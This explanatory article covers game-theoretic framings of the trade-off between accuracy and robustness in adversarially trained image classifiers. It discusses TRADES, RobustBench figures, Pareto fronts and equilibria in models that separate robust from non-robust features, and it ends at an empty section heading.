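# Game-theoretic formulations of the accuracy–robustness trade-off in classifiers

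## Two kinds of accuracy, and the terms of game theory used to weigh them

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Training a classifier to withstand deliberately altered inputs usually causes it to make more mistakes on ordinary ones, a pattern called the accuracy–robustness trade-off. Engineers must decide how many mistakes on ordinary inputs they will accept to gain this protection. Because whoever alters the inputs can study the classifier and adapt to it, many researchers treat that decision as a game in the sense of game theory, which studies choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

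### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest alteration the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The most common norm for images is ℓ∞, which limits the change to any single colour value. Image files usually store colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the scale. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

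Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave an input unchanged.

The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples made against its current version. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, write the objective in its usual form:

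$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, x is an input, y its correct label, δ the alteration, and f the classifier with parameters θ. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The inner maximum is the largest loss that an alteration within the budget can cause on a single input. The expectation E averages this loss over the data D, and the outer minimum is the smallest average that can be reached by changing the parameters. Ordinary training uses the same formula without δ and the inner maximum.

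Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). The training program calculates how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value outside the budget back within it, and repeats. Wang and colleagues use steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. The program then updates the parameters on the altered pictures and computes the next attacks against the updated classifier.

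Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even in small experiments. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy fell from 93.1% with ordinary training to 79.8% with adversarial training, which gave 45.5% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to using one set of parameters for both clean and adversarial images, which they treat as samples from two different distributions. They cite earlier theory showing that this conflict is inherent for some data.

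### Why the choice of attack matters

Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst alteration within the budget, but a real attack only searches for that alteration. If the search fails, the classifier may be robust or the search may have been poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one CIFAR-10 network scores 60.44% against the single-step fast gradient sign method and 48.10% against AutoAttack, a much stronger suite of attacks.

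The difference can be much larger than twelve points. The late-2020 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, includes a defence from the ICCV 2019 conference with a robust accuracy of 0.28% and another from ICLR 2020 with 0.26%. Both had clean accuracies near 90% or above. A common cause of such collapses is gradient masking, in which the defence leaves the network easy to fool but distorts the gradient, which shows which direction raises the loss. Attacks like PGD fail because they rely on the gradient.

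Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make this kind of error harder to make. It combines four attacks and counts a picture as correctly labelled only if the classifier still labels it correctly under every one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists the four: two variants of APGD, which is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, targeted FAB, and Square. FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. Square tries random square patches and keeps those that help the attack. Because it doesn't use gradients, it is a useful check for gradient masking. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which removes the risk that the tester will tune them badly.

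AutoAttack is still a fixed suite, so an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, can do better. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore welcome outside evaluations and aim to list the best known robust accuracy for each model. They also restrict entry to defences that generally have non-zero gradients and that label inputs without randomness or an optimisation loop. They think defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee. Some game-theoretic solutions require the defender to randomise, so the leaderboard offers no standard figure for them.

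### How large the conflict is today

The following figures come from Croce and colleagues' documentation and are based on AutoAttack and, where available, stronger evaluations. ImageNet is a much harder test than CIFAR-10, with larger photographs and a thousand classes, and its usual perturbation budget is half that of CIFAR-10.

| Test and ℓ∞ budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
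|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |

These numbers are older than they look. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project's last update before September 2025 was on 31 March 2025. The numbers are not badly out of date, though, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported self-measured results of 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the same budget and under AutoAttack.

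The top place depends on the attack. Bunzel ranks the MeanSparse model first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the RobustBench documentation lists it second with 73.10%. On ImageNet the two figures are 62.12% and 58.92%. The most likely explanation is that the lower figures come from stronger, adaptive attacks, which would mean that AutoAttack overstated this defence's robustness by two or three percentage points.

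The table understates the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models, because its robust leaders are bigger or more modern networks than the ordinary ones beside them. It shows a gap of about one point on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, and the robust ones trailed in clean accuracy by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of the 184 matches are approximate, but the ImageNet ones are all exact, and the CIFAR-10 gap is 7.92 points when only exact matches are counted. The two robust leaders in the table fall about 6 and 12 points short of the best ordinary classifiers of any design, which reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet.

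### Weighing the two accuracies

To choose between classifiers, a developer can fold the two accuracies into one score:

$$(1-q)\cdot \text{clean accuracy} + q\cdot \text{robust accuracy}$$

If q is the attack share, it is the proportion of inputs that an attacker has altered before they reach the classifier. The score is then the accuracy to expect in use, provided the attacker picks inputs at random and attacks at full strength. But q can also be a trade-off weight, a number that sets how much robust performance counts relative to clean performance. A trade-off weight expresses a preference, so measurement cannot show whether it is correct. A hospital, for example, may weight robustness heavily although attacks on it are rare.

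The alternative is to keep the two accuracies separate and plot each classifier as a point on a chart. The Pareto front is the set of classifiers for which no other classifier improves one accuracy without lowering the other. Any classifier off the front is a poor choice, since some other classifier is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. Bunzel deliberately stops at the Pareto front, arguing that any single weighted score hides information.

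A weighted sum can hide information and, worse, make some points on the Pareto front unreachable. Three CIFAR-10 classifiers from the late-2020 RobustBench list illustrate this. All three lie on that list's Pareto front, and the last three columns of the table below give their weighted scores for three values of q.

| Classifier | Clean | Robust | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
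| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 93.8 | 90.0 | 85.3 |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 92.80% | 29.35% | 92.2 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 90.8 | 89.8 | 88.6 |

The ordinary classifier is best while attacks are rare, and the leader is best once the attack share q passes the break-even point, a little over 5%. No value of q selects the classifier in the middle, although a developer who wanted at least 92% clean accuracy and some protection might well prefer it.

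For a fixed q, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and maximising the score means moving that line outwards until it touches the last available point. Each point on an outward bulge of the front is the last one touched for some slope of the line. If the front bends inwards, a straight line between two outer points passes beyond every point in the hollow, so one of those two always scores higher. Training with a weighted loss can have the same problem, because changing the weight only changes the line's slope.

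The defender can reach the hollow by tossing a coin. Suppose the defender sends each picture to the ordinary classifier or to the 2020 leader with equal probability, and the attacker must fix the alteration before the toss. Clean accuracy then averages 92.94%. If the leaderboard's robust accuracy is correct, the leader labels 65.87% of the pictures correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. It handles half of the pictures, so robust accuracy is at least 32.9%. The coin toss beats the middle classifier on both clean and robust accuracy.

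### The vocabulary of games

A player is someone who makes a choice in the game, and a payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. The payoff for a defender who runs a classifier might be the classifier's accuracy, and the payoff for an attacker might be the share of inputs it gets wrong. With those payoffs the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. The min-max formula describes a zero-sum game because the defender tries to minimize the same loss that the attacker tries to maximize.

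Real attackers may have narrower aims. Ehrenberg and colleagues give the example of somebody who tampers with road signs and gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only". They tested their adversarially trained ResNet18 against attackers who gain only from certain wrong labels. Its accuracy was 45.5% against an attacker who gains from any mistake, but averaged 58.5% against attackers with three useful wrong labels for each class and 69.9% against those with one. The network was the same in every test, so the differences come entirely from the attacker's payoffs. A defender who assumes a zero-sum game against a more selective attacker prepares for attacks that nobody has a reason to make, and loses some clean accuracy as a result. A defender who guesses the attacker's aims wrongly risks being unprepared for the attacks that do occur. Robey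 (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also has a chapter arguing for a non-zero-sum formulation of adversarial training.

In an invented example, a defender has two networks. Each classifies 80% of inputs correctly, except under the one attack built against it, which reduces its accuracy to 0%. The attacker can use either attack, but only one at a time. A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, such as always running the first network. A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities, such as tossing a fair coin to pick the network. Here, the coin toss guarantees the defender an average accuracy of 40% against either attack.

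A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the example's equilibrium, both players toss fair coins. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the defender gains by switching networks if the attack matches the network, and the attacker gains by switching attacks if it doesn't.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower sees the commitment before responding. A company that releases a classifier for anyone to download is the leader, and an attacker who then studies it is the follower. With pure strategies in the example, accuracy is 0% if the defender commits first and 80% if the attacker does. With coin tosses, it is 40% in either order, as long as the follower knows only the probabilities and not the result of the toss. In the min-max formula, too, the defender leads by setting the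 parameters and the attacker follows by choosing the alteration.

In a Bayesian game, a player does not know an opponent's type or payoffs and assigns probabilities to them. For example, an email filter's operator cannot tell in advance whether a message comes from an honest sender or a spammer. If the operator assigns probability q to the sender being a spammer, and the spammer makes the most damaging alteration within the budget, the filter's expected accuracy is the weighted sum given above.

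### Who the players are

So far the players have been people, a defender and an attacker. A second group of papers instead treats two objectives, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, as the players. Optimizing each one alone would move the parameters of a single network in a different direction. These papers use game theory to choose a compromise, such as a point on the Pareto front that two bargainers with those payoffs would both accept.

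The literature contains both games between a defender and an attacker and bargaining games between clean and robust accuracy, sometimes under very similar titles, and solving one need not solve the other. An equilibrium between defender and attacker describes what each should do given the other's behaviour, and it depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows and wants. A bargain between objectives takes the attack as given and settles how much each accuracy should count. The defender and attacker may well be in a zero-sum game, but the two accuracies are not, since both can rise together. Between the late-2020 leaderboard and the 2025 figures, the CIFAR-10 leader's clean accuracy rose from 91.10% to 93.68% and its robust accuracy from 65.87% to 73.71%.

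## TRADES: one loss function with an adjustable weight

Standard adversarial training uses only altered pictures and has no setting for how much clean accuracy should count. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed a loss with one term for clean accuracy, one for robustness, and an adjustable weight between them. They called the method TRADES, for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". It won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against roughly 2,000 submissions, and researchers still use it as a baseline for new training methods.

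### Splitting robust error in two

The derivation starts with a classifier with two labels, −1 and +1. A function f gives each input x a score, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The prediction is correct when the score and the true label y have the same sign. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary.

Natural error is one minus clean accuracy, and robust error is one minus robust accuracy. An input can count towards robust error in two ways. The classifier may already get it wrong, in which case the attacker need do nothing. Or the classifier gets it right, but the decision boundary is close enough for the attacker to push the input across. No input can do both. Zhang and colleagues call the share of correctly labelled inputs within reach of the boundary the boundary error, which gives

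$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Boundary error is therefore clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, the points that the attacker takes away. If an attacker has altered a share q of all inputs, the expected error is

$$(1-q)\,R_{\text{nat}} + q\,R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + q\,R_{\text{bdy}}$$

So a weight between 0 and 1 on the boundary error has a plain meaning: it is the attack share.

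Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how much the two errors can differ. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels alternate in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1, numbers up to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors. But every number lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can always cross a boundary, for instance by moving 0.14 to 0.09. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary to cross and is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

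| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The striped classifier's expected error is q and the constant classifier's is 50%, so the constant classifier is better only if the attacker alters more than half of the inputs.

The example proves that the conflict can exist, but we can't infer much about photographs from it. When the attacker moves 0.14 to 0.09, the new number belongs to the negative class, and the classifier counts as wrong only because robust error keeps the old label. With photographs, researchers usually assume that a cat still looks like a cat after any change within the attacker's budget.

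### From errors to a loss

Training needs a gradient, and an error count has none to offer, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count as it was. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace both errors with a smooth surrogate loss φ. They require φ to be classification-calibrated: wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign must lead to a strictly higher expected loss than the best possible score. Under this condition, and with φ non-negative and at least 1 at zero, they prove that

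$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^{*}_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^{*}_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the classifier's robust error minus the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. The first term on the right is the surrogate loss on clean inputs minus its lowest possible value, converted into an error rate by a function ψ that depends on φ. The second term, scaled by a positive number λ, is large when x and its altered version x' have scores of opposite sign, which means the attack has crossed the boundary.

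They also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. In a test with a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007.

The step from this bound to the working algorithm is looser. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ and let λ roughly absorb its effect. They call the extension to more than two labels a heuristic. So the theory supports a loss with two terms, but it doesn't supply the weight. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, write the loss in the form that is now common. With β for the trade-off weight, which takes the place of 1/λ, it is

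$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f assigns a probability to each label. Cross-entropy, CE, is minus the logarithm of the probability f assigns to the correct label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, between two sets of probabilities p and p′ is the sum of p·log(p/p′) over the labels. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more.

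An invented example illustrates what β does. Two networks classify a picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". The bold network gives "cat" a probability of 90%, which the worst alteration reduces to 60%. The cautious network gives it 70%, which also falls to 60%.

| Network | Clean loss | Divergence | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Cautious | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

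With β = 1 the bold network has the lower loss, and with β = 6 the cautious one does, although both label the cat correctly with or without an attack. The divergence penalises any change in the probabilities, even one that leaves the label the same, so a high β favours cautious networks. β = 6 also doesn't correspond to an attack share, because β multiplies this divergence, whereas q multiplies a share of errors.

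### One training step

For CIFAR-10, each training step of TRADES uses a batch of 128 images. The program first adds faint random noise to each image. Without it, the attack could not start, because the divergence between an image and itself is at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero. The program then runs ten steps of PGD to increase the divergence, with a step size of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale used for colour values. Finally, it holds the altered images fixed, computes both terms of the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the total.

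The attack compares the network's prediction on the altered picture with its prediction on the clean one, without using the correct label. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second term can therefore also be used to train the network on unlabelled pictures.

### The game inside the loss

Wei and colleagues place TRADES among the methods that model adversarial training as a minimax game. As in standard adversarial training, the defender moves first by setting the parameters θ, and the attacker then chooses a perturbation δ for each image. The defender now minimizes the whole TRADES loss, and the game is zero-sum if the attacker's payoff is that same loss.

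The attacker has no influence on the first term, which doesn't contain δ. For a given network, the alteration that maximises the divergence therefore also maximises the whole loss, whatever the positive value of β. Raising β increases how much that alteration adds to the defender's loss. The defender then chooses a different network, and the best attack changes only because the network has changed.

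A developer sets β by hand before the game begins, and each value defines a different game with its own solution. Solving the game exactly for β = 6 would give the best network for that weight, but it would not show that 6 is a better choice than 1.

The attacker's payoff is also a little odd, because it rewards any change in the prediction, whereas a real attacker gains from wrong labels. If the network mistakes a clean picture of a dog for a cat, an alteration that corrects the mistake counts as a successful attack, and training discourages the correction. Wei and colleagues propose a different attack, single point perturbation, which maximises the sum of the divergence and the cross-entropy on the altered picture, so the attack again depends on the correct label. The network then trains with plain cross-entropy on the clean and altered pictures together. This method has no β, but it still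 sets a weight by counting clean and altered pictures equally. The attacker and the defender no longer share one loss, so strictly speaking the game isn't zero-sum.

### The effect of β on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with ten values of β. Six of them appear below, with robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD (PGD-20).

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
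| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Early increases in β gain more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost than later ones do. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, which improves expected accuracy once the attack share passes 19%. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4, which improves expected accuracy only once the attack share passes 75%. That 0.4-point gain is also hardly larger than the margins of error that Zhang and colleagues report. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

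The best-known TRADES figures come from a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. It reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy with β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with β = 6. The attack was again PGD-20, with steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031. Under the same attack, a network with standard adversarial training reached 87.30% and 47.04%, so TRADES with β = 1 was more accurate on both measures. Increasing β from 1 to 6 raised natural error by 3.7 points and lowered boundary error by 11.2 points. These figures make β = 6 the better choice if attackers alter more than about a third of the inputs.

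These results are dated, and the attack used to obtain them was fairly weak. Robust accuracy changed little when PGD ran for 1,000 steps, at 48.90% for β = 1 and 56.43% for β = 6. Other attacks in the paper succeeded so rarely that they mostly measured clean accuracy, which reversed the order of the two networks. Under the paper's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the network with β = 1 scored 84.03% and the one with β = 6 scored 81.24%.

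AutoAttack, released a year later, gives lower robust accuracy than PGD for networks that other researchers have since trained with TRADES. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a ResNet-18 with 84.02% clean accuracy scores 51.59% under PGD-20 and 46.98% under AutoAttack. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a WideResNet-28-10, which is closer in size to the 2019 network and scored 57.15% under ten steps of PGD and 51.88% under AutoAttack. The 56.61% reported for the 2019 network is therefore probably several points too high.

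### Choosing the weight by search

Zhang and colleagues picked β = 1 and β = 6 after looking at results like those in the table, and researchers still choose the weight in much the same way. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses a similar weight in a method that adds a second network. It tests values from 0 to 7 and recommends 6 for robustness alone and a smaller value for better clean accuracy. In *ExGrad* (2026), raising β from 3 to 9 in TRADES lowers clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raises PGD-20 accuracy from 50.23% to 53.12%.

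*Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for a trade-off. The user sets the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy, and a program looks for the most robust network within that limit. It uses standard adversarial training, which has no β, and instead varies the perturbation budget used in training and the share of pictures altered in each batch. Raising either setting generally increased robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, much as raising a trade-off weight does, but beyond a certain point robust accuracy also fell sharply.

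Their clearest result is on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where ordinary training gave 99.3% clean accuracy. A search over 50 combinations, with no limit on the loss of clean accuracy, found a network with 70.9% clean and 40.0% robust accuracy. When the loss was limited to 14 points, the search found a network with 85.6% clean and 38.3% robust accuracy. Setting the limit raised clean accuracy by almost 15 points and lowered robust accuracy by less than two.

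The same procedure would work for β. A developer who insisted on at least 85% clean accuracy would choose β = 2 from the ResNet-18 table. Unlike a weighted score, a limit can select a network in an inward bend of the Pareto front, provided that one of the trials has produced one. But the limit is also a preference that someone has to state. The search also takes a lot of compute, because every trial is a complete training run and adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

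A search can also go wrong if it scores the trials with a weak attack. The method in *ExGrad* has its own weight, R. At R = 1.2, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises to 59.23% under PGD-20 but falls under AutoAttack, so a search that used PGD-20 would select the wrong setting. Some newer methods avoid the search by computing the weight from the gradients during training, which turns the choice into a bargaining problem between the two objectives.

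### Changes to the loss in 2025 and 2026

The second term of TRADES pushes the network to give the same output for a picture and its altered version. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that this push can be too strong. They found that PGD shifted the raw outputs of a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training less on pictures where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. They conclude that the network had already learned to keep its outputs steady on the pictures where the attack succeeded, and that the attack worked because the decision boundary was too close to them. The measurement fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the network may simply have been unsure about those pictures from the start, so that a small shift was enough.

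The RPAT method adds a loss term that penalizes uneven changes in the output between the clean image and the altered one. Halfway through the alteration, the output should have made half of its total change. The term can be added to TRADES or to standard adversarial training.

Wang, Ye and colleagues looked instead at correctly labelled pictures so close to the boundary that an attacker can change the network's prediction with a tenth of the usual budget. Varying the strength of the training attack on these pictures alone changed clean accuracy but hardly affected robust accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other pictures seriously reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore gives the attacker a smaller, fixed budget on the pictures near the boundary. It also makes two randomly varied copies of a picture, attacks both and blends the results. A consistency term encourages the network's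 prediction on the blend to match the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies.

The following results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each is an average of three runs, and the robust accuracies are all from AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| TRADES with RPAT | 80.02% | 47.47% |
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
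| Standard adversarial training with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |

Adding RPAT to TRADES has almost no effect here, perhaps partly because TRADES encourages the output to stay constant while RPAT encourages it to change evenly. The combination helps more on CIFAR-100, where it raises clean accuracy from 55.39% to 57.50% and robust accuracy from 24.51% to 25.05%.

RAAT's clean accuracy is four points higher than that of TRADES, and their robust accuracies differ by about as much as results vary between runs. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, RAAT has 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy, compared with 85.35% and 51.88% for TRADES.

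The size of that gain depends on which TRADES network is used for comparison. The ResNet-18 with 84.02% clean and 46.98% robust accuracy was also trained with TRADES, and RAAT is slightly less accurate than that network on clean images and one point more robust. A different β or other differences in training could explain why the two TRADES baselines differ by more than four points. A fairer test would be to train TRADES with many values of β and check whether RAAT lies beyond the whole trade-off curve.

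Changes outside the loss can matter more than changes to it. Wang and Liu list 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy for standard adversarial training with weight averaging, which uses the average of the parameters over many training steps as the final network. That result is on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, and its robust accuracy is about two points higher than any in the table. ReBAT, a 2023 method, also uses weight averaging, but treats training as a game between trainer and attacker and either restrains the trainer or strengthens the attack to keep the two in balance. It reaches 82.09% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy on the same network. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added RAAT to ReBAT, the scores rose to 82.76% and 51.65%.

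## A linear classifier choosing between robust and non-robust features

TRADES lets a developer weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would have to trade one for the other. A common explanation is that some useful features of an input are also easy for an attacker to alter. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a type of data constructed for the purpose. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) uses similar data to define a game simple enough to solve exactly.

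### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues use data in which the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability and each input has d + 1 numerical features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 95%, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. On clean data, the average therefore predicts the label much better than the first feature, which matches it 95% of the time.

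An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The first feature is either −1 or +1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

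### The price of the last five points

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

An input is consistent if its first feature and its weak features indicate the same label, and conflicting if they indicate opposite labels. Before an attack, the weak features indicate the true label, so the consistent inputs are the share p whose first feature is also correct, and the remaining 1 − p are conflicting. The attack reverses the weak features, which swaps these shares. An attacked consistent input looks exactly like a clean conflicting one, and vice versa, so the classifier has to treat them the same way.

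Let a be the share of consistent inputs on which the classifier contradicts both kinds of evidence, and b the share of conflicting inputs on which it gives the first feature's label. Both are mistakes on clean inputs and correct answers on attacked ones:

$$\text{clean error} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b \le \delta, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

Since p is at least one half, the classifier maximizes its robust accuracy by making all its permitted clean errors on conflicting inputs. Then a = 0 and b = δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound.

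With p = 95% and δ = 1%, conflicting inputs make up 5% of the clean data, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of them wrong. After the attack, 95% of inputs are conflicting, and the classifier is right on at most a fifth of those, or 19% of all inputs. This limit on accuracy under attack is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which the first feature alone achieves. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the limit by 19 points. Going above 95% can raise the weighted score only if attackers alter fewer than 5% of inputs.

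The theorem holds for any classifier, however complex and however much data it is trained on. One limitation, shared with the striped-line example in the TRADES paper, is that the attack makes most inputs look as though they belong to the other class.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s, with each pixel as a feature. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on ε. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they kept only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

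They also checked whether deep networks lose clean accuracy only because adversarial training never shows them unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarial training gave 79.57% clean and 41.93% robust accuracy. Leaving half of each batch unaltered raised clean accuracy to 84.72%, still well below the 92.20% from ordinary training, and lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

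### The game and its equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues allow the features to have almost any distribution. They require only that feature i has mean yμᵢ and that the features are independent of each other once the label is known. The defender chooses a weight wᵢ for each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum is the predicted label. The attacker chooses a rule δ that changes each feature of each input by at most ε. The attacker's payoff is

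$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

and the defender's payoff is minus the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. The first term, the hinge loss, is zero when the weighted sum has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and grows steadily as the sum moves the wrong way. The second term penalises large weights. Although λ is set by hand, it is not a trade-off weight, because the payoff has no term for clean accuracy. The game assumes that the attacker can alter every input, which corresponds to an attack share of 100%.

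A feature is robust if the size of its mean, |μᵢ|, is greater than ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can move its mean to zero or past it. This definition depends only on means. Balcan and colleagues point out that a feature can have the same mean in two classes but distributions so different in shape that no small alteration would make them look alike, and it would still count as non-robust.

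They prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. In this equilibrium, the attacker moves every robust feature by the full ε towards the other class, but moves each non-robust feature only until its mean is zero in both classes. The defender then does best to give the non-robust features zero weight, because any other weight adds to the penalty without lowering the hinge loss. The attacker can't do better either, since changing a feature with zero weight has no effect and the robust features have already moved as far as they can.

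In any equilibrium, the classifier puts no weight on non-robust features. If it did put weight on one, the attacker would move that feature by the full ε wherever this raised the loss, and the defender would do better by dropping it. Balcan and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier. The result depends on an attacker who alters inputs even when the predicted label stays the same. In earlier work they cite, the attacker leaves such inputs alone and no pure equilibrium exists, so any equilibrium must involve randomized strategies.

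### Why taking turns can go in circles

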